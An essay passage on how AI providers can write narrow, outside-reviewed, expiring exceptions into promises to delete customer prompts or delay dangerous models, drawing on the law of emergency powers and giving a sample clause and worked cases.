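A clause can depend on whether the provider knows that someone is probably causing serious harm and that it needs stored prompts to stop that harm, rather than on a list of known attacks. A list written in 2024 would probably have included stolen passwords but missed an attack spread over hundreds of harmless-looking prompts. Anthropic made a similar change to its safety tests that year because tests fixed in advance "may miss emerging risks".

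General wording can be broadened over time, though. GovAI traced changes to the escape clause about competitors, which was in a footnote to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023, the clause covered an "extreme emergency" that might never happen, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. The next version covered a situation that is quite likely to arise, in which another developer is about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

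If the provider has to write down its evidence before it acts, it can't as easily come up with a justification afterwards. Someone else should then read what it wrote.

### Have an outsider confirm it

In the Roman Republic, the two consuls could appoint a dictator during a crisis, but neither could appoint himself. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who proposed new rules for emergency powers after the attacks of September 11, notes that this gave the consuls every reason not to appoint one unless they really needed to. Dictators could serve for at most six months, and none of the roughly 90 in Roman history served longer.

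Likewise, the people in a company who would profit from the data shouldn't be the ones to confirm an emergency. METR's example framework has a comparable rule for models that can automate AI research. The developer's governance board and an outside organization should both approve the argument that such a model is safe before the developer uses it internally.

A provider might pick friendly reviewers. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude people with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Ackerman proposes another safeguard for committees that oversee a government's emergency powers. The opposition nominates three candidates for chair, and the majority picks the one it finds least offensive. Similarly, customers could nominate three people for each seat on a review panel and let the provider choose one.

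Even independent reviewers may approve too much, because people will blame them if they refuse and criminals then shut down a hospital, but few will notice an unnecessary approval.

Outside approval may also come too late. A thief with stolen keys can finish over a weekend, while reviewers need time to read and debate technical evidence. The Defense Department similarly objected to phoning Anthropic in the middle of an operation.

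But approval can follow a short automatic period. Ackerman would let a president act alone for a week, or two if the legislature isn't in session, after which the emergency powers would end unless legislators voted for them. A provider could likewise start keeping suspicious prompts at once and delete them if the reviewers said no. This works well for storage because deletion undoes it. Reading can't be undone, since an investigator who has read about a merger plan will remember it, so until the reviewers vote, staff should need an on-call reviewer's permission to read any of the prompts.

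A provider could exploit the automatic period by declaring a new emergency every three days and never facing a vote. To prevent this, the contract should run a single clock for each threat, however many accounts the provider adds.

### Keep it narrow and make it expire

France's constitution lets the president take whatever measures a grave crisis requires. Germany's permits only limited intrusions on basic rights, such as detention for up to four days without a court hearing. Ackerman considers the French approach wrong for terrorism because even a terrible attack would not replace the government. An AI provider dealing with stolen keys faces an even smaller threat to its survival. It can temporarily stop deleting prompts from the accounts involved while still deleting everyone else's.

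A provider that wants more data can claim that nothing narrower would work. A fixed cap, such as 1% of accounts, limits the damage if reviewers believe a false claim. But the cap would also keep the provider from getting data it needs if an attacker used more accounts than that.

An expiry date makes the provider justify the hold again, but this achieves little if the provider can also renew the hold. American presidents can extend a national emergency with a signature. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes how they routinely do so for years or even decades. The law also required Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but Congress ignored this requirement for more than 40 years.

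Ackerman would make emergency powers harder to renew each time. A simple majority of legislators could continue an emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers mildly. South Africa already has a simpler version, in which extensions after the first few months require 60% of the National Assembly.

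A fixed final date would be even simpler, but Ackerman objects that a real emergency may outlast it, which would tempt people to ignore the law.

Requiring a larger majority over time to keep a hold in place also ends some justified holds too early. Suppose each of five reviewers recognizes a justified hold 90% of the time, independently of the others. At least three will approve it 99% of the time, at least four will approve it 92% of the time, and all five will approve it only 59% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require unanimity only after the provider has had several weeks to find another way to stop the attack.

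### Changes, payment and publication

New terms should apply only to prompts that customers send after the change. The FTC's case against Gateway rested on the same principle. Applying it to models means leaving older models under their old terms, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The contract should also say how long at least one of those older models will remain available.

Notice gives customers time to leave, but a customer that has built its software around one model may find leaving too expensive. The provider should therefore also pay customers something. Ackerman wants governments to fully compensate innocent people for the time they spend in emergency detention, and he expects thousands of such people. A hold will also affect many innocent customers, including those whose keys were stolen.

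A rich provider may treat the payment as a purchase price, so the contract should still forbid commercial uses outright. If the payment is much larger than a customer's real loss, some customers may try to provoke a hold.

The provider should also publish every hold and every change to the terms. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) includes among its main requirements that a developer not change its policy in a "rushed or opaque way". Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic made five material changes to its policy in early April 2026. Its marked-up copy showed all five, but its changelog and version history didn't clearly identify two of them.

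Readers can still miss a weakened duty in a marked-up copy if it sits among minor corrections. They also need the old versions to check a list of changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework. Publishing a hold too soon could warn the attacker, so reviewers should see everything immediately and the public should get a summary later.

### A deletion promise with an exception

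Suppose a provider currently promises only to delete every prompt and answer as soon as it has sent the answer. A version that uses these ideas might read:

1. Promise: We delete each prompt and answer as soon as we have sent the answer. We never sell them or use them for training or product development.
2. Trigger: We may place a hold on an account if we have written evidence that gives us good reason to suspect serious harm through our models, and we can't stop it with the information we already have.
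3. Limit: A hold covers only accounts that the evidence points to, and never more than 1% of accounts. Only investigators may read the data, and only for that case. Until the panel votes, they also need permission from the panel member on duty.
4. Confirmation and duration: An independent panel of five receives our evidence within 24 hours. The hold ends after 72 hours unless three members find serious harm more likely than not. Their approval lasts until day 14. Four members can extend it to day 28, and after that all five can extend it by up to 14 days at a time. Adding accounts doesn't restart the clock. After a refusal, we need new evidence to try again.
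5. Remedy: We delete the data within 24 hours of the end of a hold, unless the law forbids it. We tell you about the hold within 30 days of its start. Unless you caused the harm, we pay you one month's fees for each week or part of a week, and you may leave with a refund of anything you paid in advance. If we break this clause, we owe you twelve months' fees.
6. Publication: Within 30 days of the end of a hold, we publish its dates, the number of accounts, the general reason and the votes.
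7. Changes: We give 90 days' notice of any change, which applies only to prompts you send afterwards. You may leave with the same refund. We can't change term 1 without your signature.

The clause gives most deadlines in hours or days because vaguer wording leaves room for delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer had promised in February to notify "immediately" and later adopted wording that gave it more discretion.

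Few providers could keep five qualified people on call by themselves, but several could share a panel. Not many suitable organizations exist yet. GovAI argues that a developer's commitment to work with outside reviewers would help create such organizations by showing demand for them.

### Three tests of the clause

Imagine that the provider has 10,000 accounts under this clause, each paying $4,000 a month. It faces three events:

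- A real attack: A hospital finds an intruder's notes that mention the provider's model. The provider's saved classifier results show the same rare mix of warnings in 40 accounts.
- A commercial wish: A product manager wants three months of customers' prompts to improve a tool for drafting contracts.
- An ambiguous signal: Within a week, six accounts ask about the same flaw in power station software. They could belong to one attacker, or to six engineering firms that read the same public warning.

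| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Keep new prompts from the 40 accounts, and read them if the member on duty agrees | Continue if at least three members approved by day 3 | Continue only if all five approved by day 28 |
| Commercial wish | Keep nothing, but ask customers to volunteer | Use new prompts from customers who have signed an agreement | The same |
| Ambiguous signal, which only two members find convincing | Keep new prompts from the six accounts, and read them if the member on duty agrees | Keep nothing, having deleted the data by day 4; ask the six customers for help | Start another hold only with new evidence |

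In the real attack, the investigators can't recover anything that the provider deleted before day 1. But the thief keeps working, and by day 7 the new prompts show that one person is using all 40 accounts. The provider warns the customers, who cancel their stolen keys, and it lifts the hold on their accounts.

On day 10 the thief returns with keys from 12 other customers. The provider adds those accounts, but it still needs four votes to continue past day 14 and five to continue past day 28. If it gets them, it will owe $304,000 by the end of day 30: one month's fees to each of the first 40 customers and three months' fees to each of the other 12. That is cheap if the thief was about to shut down a hospital, though the provider may bear little of that damage.

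The provider was lucky that the hospital found the notes. The clause helps the provider investigate a suspected attack, but not discover one that shows up only in stored prompts. Discovering that kind of attack would still require customers to accept something like monitoring of logs in their own storage.

The product manager might try to disguise the commercial wish as an emergency. Even if the member on duty believed this, the provider could keep at most three days of prompts from 100 accounts before the vote. That is one three-thousandth of what the manager wanted, if accounts send similar amounts. If all the prompts were worth $6 million, this share would be worth $2,000, and the provider would owe those 100 customers $4.8 million for breaking the clause, assuming somebody found out. A provider could still keep prompts secretly and never declare a hold, so customers would need an auditor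 to check that it was deleting them.

The ambiguous signal is the hardest case. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that the six accounts belong to an attacker who would cause $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $6 million, which is probably far more than a longer hold would cost six engineering firms. The clause still requires the provider to delete the accounts' prompts.

The drafter could let the panel approve a hold at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. But the provider supplies the evidence, so it would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm. I would limit the adjustment to a fixed lower standard for threats to life, perhaps one chance in five, which seems worth the risk when a hold covers so few accounts.

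### A promise to delay a model

A promise to hold back a dangerous model protects people who have no contract with the developer. Several terms have to change.

| Term | Promise to delete prompts | Promise to delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Keep some prompts | Give some users the model early |
| Automatic period | 72 hours of storage | 72 hours of access for vetted defenders only |
| What expires | Permission to keep prompts | Permission for early access, but not the delay |
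| Where changes apply | Prompts that customers send later | Models that the developer hasn't started training |
| Remedy | Payment and a right to leave | A fine, or a deposit that the developer loses |

The public can't leave or ask for its fees back. A developer could put the promise in a framework that a regulator enforces, or deposit money with an outside trustee and forfeit the money if it releases the model too soon. The deposit would have to be large, because losing $10 million wouldn't deter a developer that would make $200 million by releasing a model a month early.

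The automatic period has to be much narrower because the developer can't undo what criminals do in 72 hours with a model. If it publishes the weights, it can't get them back. But it could immediately let engineers who defend hospital software use the model on the developer's servers, then cut off their access if the panel refused approval.

If the delay expired unless the panel renewed it, the developer could get its release by waiting, and requiring a larger majority for each renewal would make this easier. The delay should therefore last until the developer meets the safety standard, and the requirement for growing majorities should apply only to early access.

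This creates a problem if the standard turns out to be impossible to meet. METR accepted in 2023 that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if a model needed protections that nobody knew how to build. A company with competitors close behind would be under great pressure to abandon such a promise. Letting the panel review the standard every six months, and replace it with one that protects the public equally well, would correct a badly written standard but wouldn't help if no adequate protection existed.

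The developer should settle the standard before it starts training a model. Otherwise it could finish the model, find the safeguards too difficult, and weaken the standard before release. Someone outside management also has to approve any weakening. At Anthropic, that could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the board also needed the Trust's approval to change the approval requirement itself.

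An exception that applies when competitors are careless would also need outside confirmation, because a rival might show an independent panel evidence about its safeguards that it would not show another developer.
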